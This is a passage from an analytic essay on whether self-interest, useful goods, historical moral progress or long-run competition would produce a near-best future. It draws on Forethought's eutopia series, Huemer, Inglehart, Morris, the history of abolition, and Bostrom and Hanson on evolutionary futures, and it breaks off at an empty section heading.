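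Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that the success of self-interest in producing wealth is a poor guide, because almost everyone can see what money is good for, whereas people may be wrong about what is ultimately good for them. They even doubt that self-interest is the best way to produce wealth, since people who worked for the world's wealth as termites work for their colony might have produced more in the long run.

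### Useful goods

Their other candidate is goods that help with almost any goal. Whatever people want in the future, they will probably need to acquire knowledge and build impressive machines, and they may spread life and other complex systems in the process. They will also try to satisfy their own preferences and those of any beings they create. If some of these things are good in themselves, the future will contain a lot of value that people produced only as a means to something else.

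Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a process would produce enough of a good it does not aim at. They compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well read is useful. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she never opens. In general, people who value something only as a means stop producing it when they have enough for their purpose. The problem is worse if the most valuable things are not useful at all, or if something useful is bad in itself. The spread of life may be an example of something useful but bad, because life as it exists on Earth includes animals that eat others alive.

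The comparison with Alice assumes that more books are better. If the value lies in reading them, Bob may do better than Alice, because he has a reason to read what he buys. Likewise, people who need knowledge for some purpose have a reason to check that it is true, which collectors of impressive theories may lack. So seeking what is useful can lead people to the valuable part of a good, but it also leads them to neglect whatever has no use, such as the grammar of a language nobody speaks any more.

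Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that useful goods might make the future very good in absolute terms, but they place more hope in bargains between people who aim at the good and people who want other things. Their verdict that the correlations are too weak depends on how demanding their standard is. A world where children no longer die of cancer requires much less than half of all achievable value. Nearly everyone wants a cure available for their own family, and once researchers have found one, other people's children can often have it for little more than the cost of making the drug. Self-interest and useful knowledge might well bring about most of that ideal. They are much less likely to bring about universal kindness, which includes kindness to those who can't return it.

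## How much must go right for an ideal to be met?

A country with no famine has met one human ideal, even if its government is corrupt. Freedom from famine is a *threshold* ideal, because a country meets it by passing a certain point, and more food after that makes no difference to whether it is met. The abolition of slavery is another. A *maximal* ideal requires a world close to the best that people could achieve, and a world without famine or slavery could still fall far short of that. A process that does not aim at human ideals may therefore be likely to realise one ideal and very unlikely to realise another.

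Some threshold ideals are hard to meet. Taken literally, the ideal of a world without needless suffering is violated if even one child is in needless pain. A maximal ideal becomes harder to meet when the best possible outcome improves. Suppose a country cures 40 of every 100 children with cancer when nobody can cure more than 45. If a discovery makes it possible to cure 99 and the country doesn't adopt it, the country drops from 89% of what is possible to 40%, although no child is worse off than before.

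### Measuring a future against the best one

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a wonderful future would probably fall far short of the best feasible one. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only one future in 10,000 would be better. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

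Moorhouse and MacAskill measure these percentages on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has value p if getting it for certain would be as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction. A future that is not mostly great would therefore be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

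Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a future it calls *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, admits that its writers' own intuitions strongly favour this future over a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction, but concludes that those intuitions are mistaken. Even if they are, that doesn't oblige anyone to take the gamble. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* allows that a gamble could be better than a sure thing and that it could still be wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

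### What a happy world could be missing

People in a common-sense utopia might be content even though their world lacks most of the value it could have had. One reason comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that future people can support either 10 billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is five times better. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. If that level is 10, each of the trillion lives counts as −5, and the larger population is worse than no population at all. Whichever option people choose, they lose most of the available value on one of the two views. They might not notice the loss, since adding more people doesn't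 make anyone already alive better off.

Digital beings, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think will probably far outnumber biological ones, raise a similar problem. If people own digital beings as they own software today, their lives may be much worse than they could have been, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If digital beings get the vote instead, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on moral views that give special importance to human values.

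People could also build their world around the wrong theory of wellbeing, since hedonism and its rivals diverge in extreme cases. Forethought suggests that this is because philosophers test their theories against much the same everyday intuitions. The theories that become popular therefore agree about everyday cases but can differ elsewhere, just as different curves can pass through the same few points and then separate. If friendship and knowledge matter as well as pleasure, a world of constant bliss without them might contain almost nothing of value.

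People have often overlooked flaws of this size. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even the victims of slavery and similar practices often did not see that these practices were wrong, and that on most moral views the present contains some catastrophe. For a cosmopolitan, it is the millions of children who die every year of easily preventable diseases; for an opponent of abortion, it is more than 70 million abortions; and for anyone who cares about animals, it is the tens of billions of them living in misery on farms.

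These outlooks can't all be right, though, and the fact that each one condemns the present doesn't show that the correct one would. Someone who thinks freedom and abundance are enough can accept that a religious conservative would hate common-sense utopia and still think just as well of it. But the historical cases should make her less confident, because plenty of slave owners thought their societies were in good order.

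Yudkowsky had earlier defended a more extreme version of the argument. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) holds that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth, and that losing a single value could be enough to ruin it. For example, a civilisation that never got bored might replay its best experience for ever, and one without consciousness might make great discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most damage. When readers argued that things might turn out well anyway, he compared them to people explaining why their lottery ticket would win, despite a "big space, small target, poor aim".

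In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky answered that people call the result fortunate only because they judge it by the values it gave them. Others thought that some human values would survive unaided because they are useful. An agent that never tires of one activity, for example, will miss better ones. But if a single missing value can ruin everything, the survival of many others doesn't help much. The dispute therefore depends on how the parts of a good future combine.

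### Multiplying and averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they multiply. In their model, the value of the future depends on several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors,

value = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

If a future's value is the product of five independent factors that each average 0.5, the average value is 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which Forethought uses as the best feasible future here, scores about 0.48. One low factor can make the product low even when the others are high. Forethought gives an example with six factors, five of which score 0.87 or more while the other scores 0.03. Their product is 0.021, although they average 0.78.

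The essay doesn't work out how many futures in the model are mostly great, but there is a formula for it. The chance that the product of five such factors is greater than x is

P = 1 − x(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln x

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, so t is about 1.43 and P is about 1.5%. If we use the essay's definition, which puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, that future scores about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures score at least half that.

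The same five factors give very different results if they combine in other ways. Only the 0.48 in this table comes from the essay; the other figures are new calculations.

| How the five factors combine | Score at the 99.9th percentile | Futures that reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.995 | 13% |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product), independent | 0.86 | 41% |
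| Averaged, independent | 0.87 | about 70% |

So the result depends on the choice to multiply rather than average. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with the example of someone whose life is going very well except that she has severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to an average person's than to that of someone with no such problem. Some parts of a good future do seem to work this way, since no amount of freedom would make up for nobody being conscious. Other parts can substitute for one another. A society with less variety might make up for it by being kinder, and in such cases averaging is closer to the truth.

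Even if every factor is indispensable, the factors don't necessarily multiply. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any factor is zero, and it ranks every pair of futures in the same order as the product does. The two formulas differ only in how they rank gambles. An even chance of perfection or extinction has an expected value of 0.5 under both. A future with all five factors at 0.8 is worse than that gamble under the product, which is 0.33, but much better under the geometric mean, which is 0.8. Yudkowsky's examples of futures ruined by a single flaw can't show which formula is right, because they are consistent with both.

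The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about how to treat digital beings will probably think carefully about population ethics too, and a careless tyrant might get both wrong. In *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same series, MacAskill calculates that if five factors are perfectly correlated, the average value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no factor improves on average. Real correlations would be weaker, and even with perfect correlation 87% of futures fall short of mostly great, so this objection weakens the conclusion less than the objection about substitution does.

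One reader of the summary objected that if value is so fragile, improving any one factor still leaves the future a failure. MacAskill replied that this depends on how many factors there are. Perfecting one factor doubles the average value, which raises it from 1/32 to 1/16 if there are five factors but leaves it near zero if there are a hundred, because it starts below 10⁻³⁰.

Some supporters of the argument divide futures more sharply into near-best and nearly worthless than the model does. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. That estimate isn't comparable with the 1.5%, because it includes the possibility that people will deliberately aim at the best future with the help of superintelligent AI. To simplify the calculation, he then supposes that all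 other futures in which humanity survives are worth 1% as much. In the product model, about 60% of futures are worth between 1% and 50% of the best feasible one. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since no factor can be negative. In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that the series set such futures aside to keep its argument focused, not because they are very unlikely.

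### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that doesn't depend on multiplying. It concerns the futures in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. Very few of these futures, perhaps less than 1%, are mostly great on a *fussy* moral view, while many are on an *easygoing* one.

On a *linear* view, twice the resources put to the same use produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. Human beings could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The total also depends on how well each galaxy is used, so a civilisation that used 70% of them and got 70% of the best possible value from each would achieve only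 49%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity may well spread that far without anyone aiming at the good, so their case depends on how well people would use the resources they reached. They argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, just as the richest people are far richer than most. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, since people can't easily measure how intense a memory is. But an advanced civilisation could use a galaxy in an enormous number of ways, and it would be surprising if many of them were nearly as good as the best.

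Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, and that is a reason to prefer a *bounded* view, on which value approaches a ceiling, so that each extra galaxy of happy people adds less than the one before.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large, and has so many other inhabitants, that everything humanity could do would change its total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is nearly linear in practice and therefore fussy. A view is easygoing only if it puts a low ceiling on the value that humanity itself adds.

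It also matters how such a view combines good things with bad ones. Let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia, and let f(x) = x / (1 + x), so that a single unit gets halfway to a ceiling of 1. This formula is only an illustration. With g units of good and b units of bad, the value could be either

- f(g) − f(b), which counts goods and bads separately, or
- f(g − b), which subtracts the bads first.

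Suppose a civilisation spreads over 10²² stars and flourishes at all but one, which contains a unit of bad. If we value goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad takes away 0.5, so the future just misses being mostly great. If we instead subtract the bads from the goods first, the future is worth almost exactly 1.

Only the second formula gives an easygoing view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Under this formula, if a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, the total is 0, the same as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great. They also object to judging the universe only by what humanity adds. On that view, one option can be better than a second even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.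 If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, which makes extinction look attractive.

A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a bounded function of the number of people. One extra utopia would then barely change the average, so it couldn't tip the scale. The reply accepted this but pointed out that the other two problems remain. The proposal might not be very easygoing either, because the average life would have to be at least half as good as the best achievable average.

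Easygoing views are hard to state without odd results, but fussy views have odd results too. Linear views imply that we should take the gamble on a 0.001% chance, and if goods and bads count separately, one bad star can spoil an otherwise flourishing universe. Someone may reasonably be more confident that common-sense utopia would be mostly great than in any of the principles that count against it, but she would have to accept that nobody has yet found a good general theory to support her judgement.

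### Is the best future the right standard?

Describing a good future as a percentage of the best possible value can make it sound bad. Moorhouse concedes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series has a "missing mood". A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren, but its joys and discoveries would be real and could dwarf everything good that people have achieved so far. On what people should aim at, another participant preferred to ask how to keep society moving towards better places instead of how to reach the best one.

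The percentages also assume that one scale can rank all possible futures. Someone might think that a world of a few very long lives is neither better nor worse than a world of many ordinary ones, nor equally good. Then no gamble can determine what fraction of the best future's value she would be getting. Forethought calls the existence of a single scale "a very substantive assumption" and leaves the question for further work.

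People who accept a single scale may still be unsure which moral view is right. In one of the essay's examples, someone divides her confidence equally among three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views. Its average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53, so it counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it assumes that the stakes are equally high on every view. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the best feasible future on the linear view became vastly better. To keep that future's value at 1, someone averaging this way would have had to cut the linear view's influence on any familiar choice to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the linear view more influence,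 but they call comparisons of stakes between views "very thorny". So whether common-sense utopia is mostly great can depend on how someone compares moral views, even if she never changes her mind about any of them.

Threshold ideals avoid most of these difficulties, because people can tell whether a famine is happening without knowing the value of the best feasible future. Suppose someone in the five-factor model wants only to avoid disaster, defined as a score below 0.1 on any factor. Each factor avoids disaster 90% of the time, so all five do in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of futures. By comparison, only 1.5% of all futures in the model are mostly great.

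Even if each of many ideals is likely to be met, meeting all of them may be unlikely. If someone had fifty independent ideals, each with a 90% chance of being met, all fifty would be met in only about 0.5% of futures. Universal kindness combines many ideals in this way, since it covers prisoners, hens and perhaps digital beings, and a society can be kind to some of them while being cruel to others.

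## Has history moved toward human ideals without being steered?

Slavery is illegal in every country today, though two centuries ago it was legal in much of the world. If the world has also moved closer to many other ideals, and nobody planned the overall change, then processes that don't aim at ideals may deserve more trust than the earlier arguments would justify. But people campaigned for most reforms, and history supports trusting such processes only to the extent that the reforms would have happened without those campaigners.

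### What has improved

The philosopher Michael Huemer collects much of the evidence for moral progress in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He also cites estimates that 10 to 30% of all deaths in small-scale stateless societies were killings by other people. These estimates are less secure because they come from a few anthropological studies and from skeletons at a small number of sites, and archaeologists may be more likely to write about a site if they find a massacre there. Huemer also reports that there were no genuine democracies in 1800, and that about half of all countries were democracies by the early 2010s.

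Extreme poverty has fallen even faster. The World Bank counted around 2 billion people in extreme poverty in 1990. By 2019 that number had dropped by roughly 70%, although the world's population had grown by more than 2 billion. Most of the drop came from economic growth, so it is a good example of what self-interest can do.

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that growth also changes what people value. According to his *Cultural Evolution* (2018), people who can't count on surviving tend to support a strong leader and unite against outsiders. After the Second World War, a generation in rich countries grew up taking survival for granted, and cared more about freedom to live as they chose. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) uses two scales from his work, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to *self-expression* values. Self-expression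 values include tolerance of gay people and foreigners, gender equality and a say in political decisions.

Inglehart argues that attitudes to gay people and to gender equality changed slowly at first, as younger, more tolerant generations replaced older ones. Once the new attitudes were dominant, the pressure to conform, which had slowed the change, began to speed it up. He also thinks that self-expression values lead to democracy more than the reverse, because they had already spread in several authoritarian countries before the wave of democratisation around 1990.

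Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, had found the same general shift in surveys of 65 societies, but also that a country's Protestant, Confucian or Communist past still influenced its values after it grew rich. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reported on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily life, and found that these rules had become more permissive.

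If Inglehart is right, economic growth has some tendency to promote tolerance, even though hardly anyone pursued growth for that reason. But he thought the same mechanism could also work in reverse, with falling security bringing back the demand for strong leaders and hostility to outsiders. He blamed the recent rise of authoritarian movements in rich countries on inequality.

### Huemer's argument from moral truth

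Huemer thinks values have become more liberal because liberalism is true. He uses "liberalism" to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He points out that attitudes to slavery, war, torture, votes for women and empire moved in this direction over centuries and in nearly every part of the world. He compares this with science, in which people from very different cultures started with different myths about the Earth's origin and ended up agreeing on its age.

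He argues against debunking arguments that trace all moral beliefs to genes and culture. Genes can't explain the trend, since racists did not suddenly start having fewer children in the 1960s, when the United States abolished its segregation laws. If each reform had a separate cultural explanation, it would be a remarkable coincidence that slavery became unprofitable just as unrelated causes were making torture seem less useful and democracy more attractive.

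Moral facts don't physically cause events, so Huemer has to say how the injustice of slavery could explain its abolition. He answers with an argument about what was probable.

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
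5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Huemer supports it by noting that some people are a little less biased than their neighbours. They seldom see the whole truth, but they may notice one error and campaign against it. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, because the qualities that helped them see the error also help people become writers or leaders. The next generation then starts from a better position. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted religious toleration, they could more easily see that atheists should be tolerated too.

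This would be a limited kind of grounded correspondence, since slavery would have ended partly because it was wrong, but only because people saw that it was. But articulate, influential people can also lead a society into error. In the early twentieth century, professors and progressive reformers campaigned for eugenics, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under the laws they promoted. Huemer can reply that eugenics lost in the end, but that owed a good deal to Nazi Germany's military defeat, which wasn't the result of better arguments.

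The coincidence Huemer describes also disappears if all the reforms share a cause other than moral truth, and the growing security Inglehart describes is an obvious candidate. Huemer considers a version of this idea, in which a gene makes people liberal when they are safe and rich. He objects that the aristocrats of the past were safe and rich, yet they oppressed others. But an aristocrat's comfort depended on keeping peasants subordinate, so he had much more to lose from equality than a Swedish teacher does today. The effect also doesn't require a special gene, because people may learn liberal attitudes from growing up among strangers who don't threaten them.

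### Morris's rival explanation

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris offers a different common cause, arguing that the way a society captures energy determines which values will succeed in it. Among foragers, Morris says, people did better if they valued equality and were ready to settle disputes violently. Farming societies needed landlords, labourers and kings, so they rewarded belief in hierarchy and left less room for private violence. Societies that run on fossil fuels do best when large numbers of educated people can move, trade and choose their work, which favours democracy and gender equality.

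Morris's slogan is that "each age gets the thought it needs". *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) explains the mechanism as a kind of cultural group selection, in which communities whose values suited farming outlasted the others.

Morris and Huemer can explain much of the same evidence, but they expect different things from the future. If liberal values spread because they are true, people will probably keep them and improve on them. If they spread because they suited societies that run on coal and oil, they may fade when the source of energy changes. Morris thinks it very likely that some of today's most cherished values will stop being useful. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who replies to Morris in the book, objects that people think their values are correct, rather than treating them as useful devices. That is a fair description of valuing something,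 but medieval lords presumably also thought that hierarchy was correct.

Some industrial societies also don't fit Morris's account. The Soviet Union burned enormous amounts of coal and oil without becoming democratic, and the oil monarchies of the Gulf are rich and autocratic today. Morris can say that the Soviet Union lost to more open competitors. The Gulf states are harder for him to explain, although they earn much of their income by selling energy and so depend less on what their citizens can do.

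### The abolition of slavery

Abolition is a good test of these theories because historians have studied it closely. Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry, and that Britain turned against it when the sugar colonies declined and manufacturers no longer gained from protecting them.

Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977). He showed that the slave colonies had a larger share of British trade around 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade, than a few decades earlier. Planters also had plenty of new land to cultivate in Trinidad and Guiana. He argued that Britain had damaged a profitable and growing business. Industry also increased the demand for slaves in the American South, which grew cotton for Lancashire's steam-powered mills. The number of enslaved people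 there rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. This is a problem for Morris's account, because early fossil-fuel capitalism made slavery in the South more valuable before anyone abolished it there.

Drescher gives most of the credit to a mass campaign. In 1792, Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade with some 390,000 signatures, and hundreds of thousands of people gave up West Indian sugar. Enslaved people also fought for their freedom. Those in Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804, and a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not go on. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies, under an act of 1833, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave the slaves nothing. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing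 the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income every year for sixty years, which is more than countries usually pay to get rid of something they no longer find useful.

Economic conditions still mattered. The northern American states, which had relatively few slaves, abolished slavery much earlier than the southern ones. Economic growth also gave British campaigners newspapers, good roads and a large middle class to canvass.

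But none of this explains why the campaign began when it did. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) points out that many people in Britain disliked slavery for decades but did nothing about it. The American Revolution changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show that their nation and empire still had moral worth. A small number of Quakers and Anglicans, who had their own religious reasons for wanting a cause, then organised the movement. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters of Virginia and South Carolina could have joined those of Jamaica in resisting Parliament.

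If the Revolution had failed, slavery might still have been abolished, because another movement might have started somewhere else a generation or two later. But abolition wasn't automatic even after it began. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again only in 1848. Modern industry is evidently compatible with forced labour if a government is willing to use it. In the 1940s, Nazi Germany used millions of forced labourers in its industrial economy, and the Soviet Union ran mines and building sites with prisoners.

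Huemer asks whether it can be a coincidence that so many countries abolished slavery. It was not a coincidence, but the countries did not decide independently either. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that many of them acted under pressure from Britain. Brazil, for instance, ended its slave trade in 1850 after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours. The countries' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that abolition was right than it would be if each had reached that conclusion separately.

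The history of abolition supports the leverage premise better than it supports optimism about processes that do not aim at human ideals. Economic change made abolition easier in some places and more expensive in others, and people aiming at justice did much of the remaining work.

### Evidence in the other direction

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, more than eight for every living human. The economic growth that lifted people out of poverty also let them buy more meat, which moved the world further from universal kindness. Huemer finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. That may be true even of attitudes to animals, since many people now object to cruelty that their ancestors would have ignored. But people now treat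 animals much worse than they did, and Huemer's definition of liberalism doesn't cover this because it concerns persons.

Huemer also wrote that democracy appeared poised to take over the globe. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems, now reports a long decline in democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005.

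How bad this is depends on whether one counts countries or people. V-Dem rates liberal democracy from 0 to 1.

| Average | Peak | Fall since the peak | Year with a similar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Each person counts equally | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |

The second fall is larger because several very populous countries, including India, have become less democratic. Nord and colleagues also find that governments in 33 countries are using torture substantially more, a practice Huemer lists among those humanity has left behind. Even so, the world is far more democratic than it was in 1800, and democracy has recovered from a reversal before. By the political scientist Samuel Huntington's count, the number of democracies fell from 29 in 1922 to 12 in 1942, then rose again after the Allies won the Second World War. An optimist can fairly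 call the current decline a dip in a long upward trend, but should be less comfortable that the last recovery depended on who won that war.

Some evidence also counts against the convergence that Huemer's argument needs. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed 406,185 people's answers to 40 World Values Survey questions, collected in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and the gaps grew most on tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries in how justifiable people find homosexuality more than doubled.

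Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, as Inglehart would predict, but the gap in acceptance grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on another value, with the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in a child falling from 39% to 18% in Australia and rising from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

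The economist Robin Hanson, who worries that cultures are drifting in harmful directions, discussed the study in *World Value Drift*, on Overcoming Bias. The study suggests that the agreement on slavery is unusual, and that getting richer doesn't lead every society to the same values. It doesn't refute Huemer outright. The growth in differences has slowed since the early surveys, four decades is a short time by his standards, and the survey has no question about whether slavery is acceptable, presumably because hardly anyone would now say yes.

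### Judging the past by present values

People today learned their values from the same history that they are judging. They would probably have seen progress in it whatever had happened, and a simple model shows why. Let v(t) be a society's position on some moral question in year t, and suppose that it moves up or down at random each year, by steps with an average of zero and a variance of σ². People living in year T treat their own position as correct. For them, the expected squared error of an earlier year t is

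E[(v(T) − v(t))²] = σ²(T − t)

This shrinks steadily to zero as t approaches the present. The typical error 400 years ago is twice what it was 100 years ago. Everyone who looks back therefore sees long progress towards the truth, although the values are only changing at random. In the same model, the expected squared error for a future year s is σ²(s − T), which grows with time. If the model is right, people who see steady progress in the past should therefore expect steady decline in the future.

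Huemer argues that random changes would not keep going in the same direction, yet many countries extended the vote first to poorer men and then to women, so something probably drove these changes. But this pattern doesn't show whether the driver was moral truth, growing security or fossil fuels, and a steady drift towards false values would also look like progress to the people who ended up holding them.

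The bias affects some of the evidence more than the rest. A farmer in 1300 would have been delighted that his descendants would rarely starve or be murdered, and slaves in every century have tried to escape. The decline of hunger, murder and slavery is therefore an improvement by the standards of people who lived before it. But the farmer would have been horrified by divorce and the decline of religion, so anyone who counts these as progress is relying much more on values that came later.

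### Why past progress may not continue

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the world has improved on slavery, civil rights and the treatment of women, but they think this is only weak evidence that people will eventually converge on the right values. Besides the bias towards the present, they point out that the trend need not continue under several possible explanations of it. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and the trend would have been more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because they help post-industrial economies to grow, an advantage they could lose if advanced AI made human labour worthless. Or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely.

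Outward pressure can change sincere beliefs. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People may also agree today mainly because they haven't thought for long. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles.

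Whether history shows progress also depends on the moral view used to judge it. On the total view, the fall in family size may have been an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live in the United States. Few people consider smaller families a moral failure, but people seldom notice when their society gets worse by standards they don't hold.

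Moorhouse and MacAskill's most important reason is that much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty came from victims who spoke for themselves, which many of the remaining victims can't do. Workers went on strike, women marched for the vote, and black Americans boycotted buses. The chickens that people kill, some 200 million a day, can't organise protests, and digital minds that enjoyed their servitude wouldn't complain.

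Some reforms have succeeded without the victims' help. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. Huemer's reformers, who follow an argument further than their neighbours do, could in principle speak for anyone. But the 1822 law required little of most voters, and the hens got larger cages but were still slaughtered. People not yet born are in an even worse position. When a fishing fleet empties a bay, today's fishermen can lobby for a larger catch, but the people who will find no fish there in fifty years can't object.

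## Would long-run competition favour or wear away what people value?

Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than foragers. Farming spread anyway, because the same land could feed more farmers than foragers, and the larger group tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi warns in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that something similar could happen to civilisation as a whole. In an *evolutionary future*, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

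Such a future needn't be bad. Many descendants of those farmers now live longer and more comfortably than any forager did, but they live at an unusual time. Assadi points out that countries can now keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. They can do this partly because incomes are far above subsistence, and partly because technology changes too fast for any one way of running a society to drive out the others. If technology stops improving while populations keep growing, competition could again decide how most people live.

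### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined two ways in which competition could remove everything that people care about. In one, people exist as software. An accountant could replace her arithmetic with a faster module that anyone can buy, and later replace her planning and social skills too. Firms that combined such modules efficiently might do better than firms that employed whole minds. The result could be an enormously complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a society like this "a Disneyland without children".

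In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but never have fun. People enjoy jokes, music and dancing, perhaps partly because these are hard to do well, so our ancestors could use them to show possible mates and allies that they were healthy and clever. If future employers could inspect a mind directly, nobody would need to show off, and workers who spent time on music would lose out to those who didn't.

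The scenario without consciousness assumes that unconscious modules can do everything conscious minds can, and nobody knows whether that is true. The scenario without fun depends on what motivates the best workers. Assadi notes that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either could make them productive, so we couldn't tell from their success whether their lives were good.

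In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will consciously value having descendants above all. Natural selection has made animals behave roughly as if they wanted as many descendants as possible, but it did so by giving them a jumble of other desires. When conditions change, these desires can stop leading to descendants, as when people who want sex use contraception. Creatures that directly wanted descendants would notice and adjust. Hanson thinks his prediction holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any government that allows enough selection. If a democratic world government controlled who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it.

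If Hanson is right, kindness will survive only where it helps the kind person's lineage. He gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants in the long run as a result. She helps civilisation today but makes people like her rarer in the future. Parents who cared only about having descendants might still look after their children well, since neglected children are less likely to have children of their own, but they would have no such reason to look after hens. Hanson adds that some arrangements may allow maximising reproduction to serve other values too, though he doubts that people could sustain one for long.

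### What happens when competition weakens

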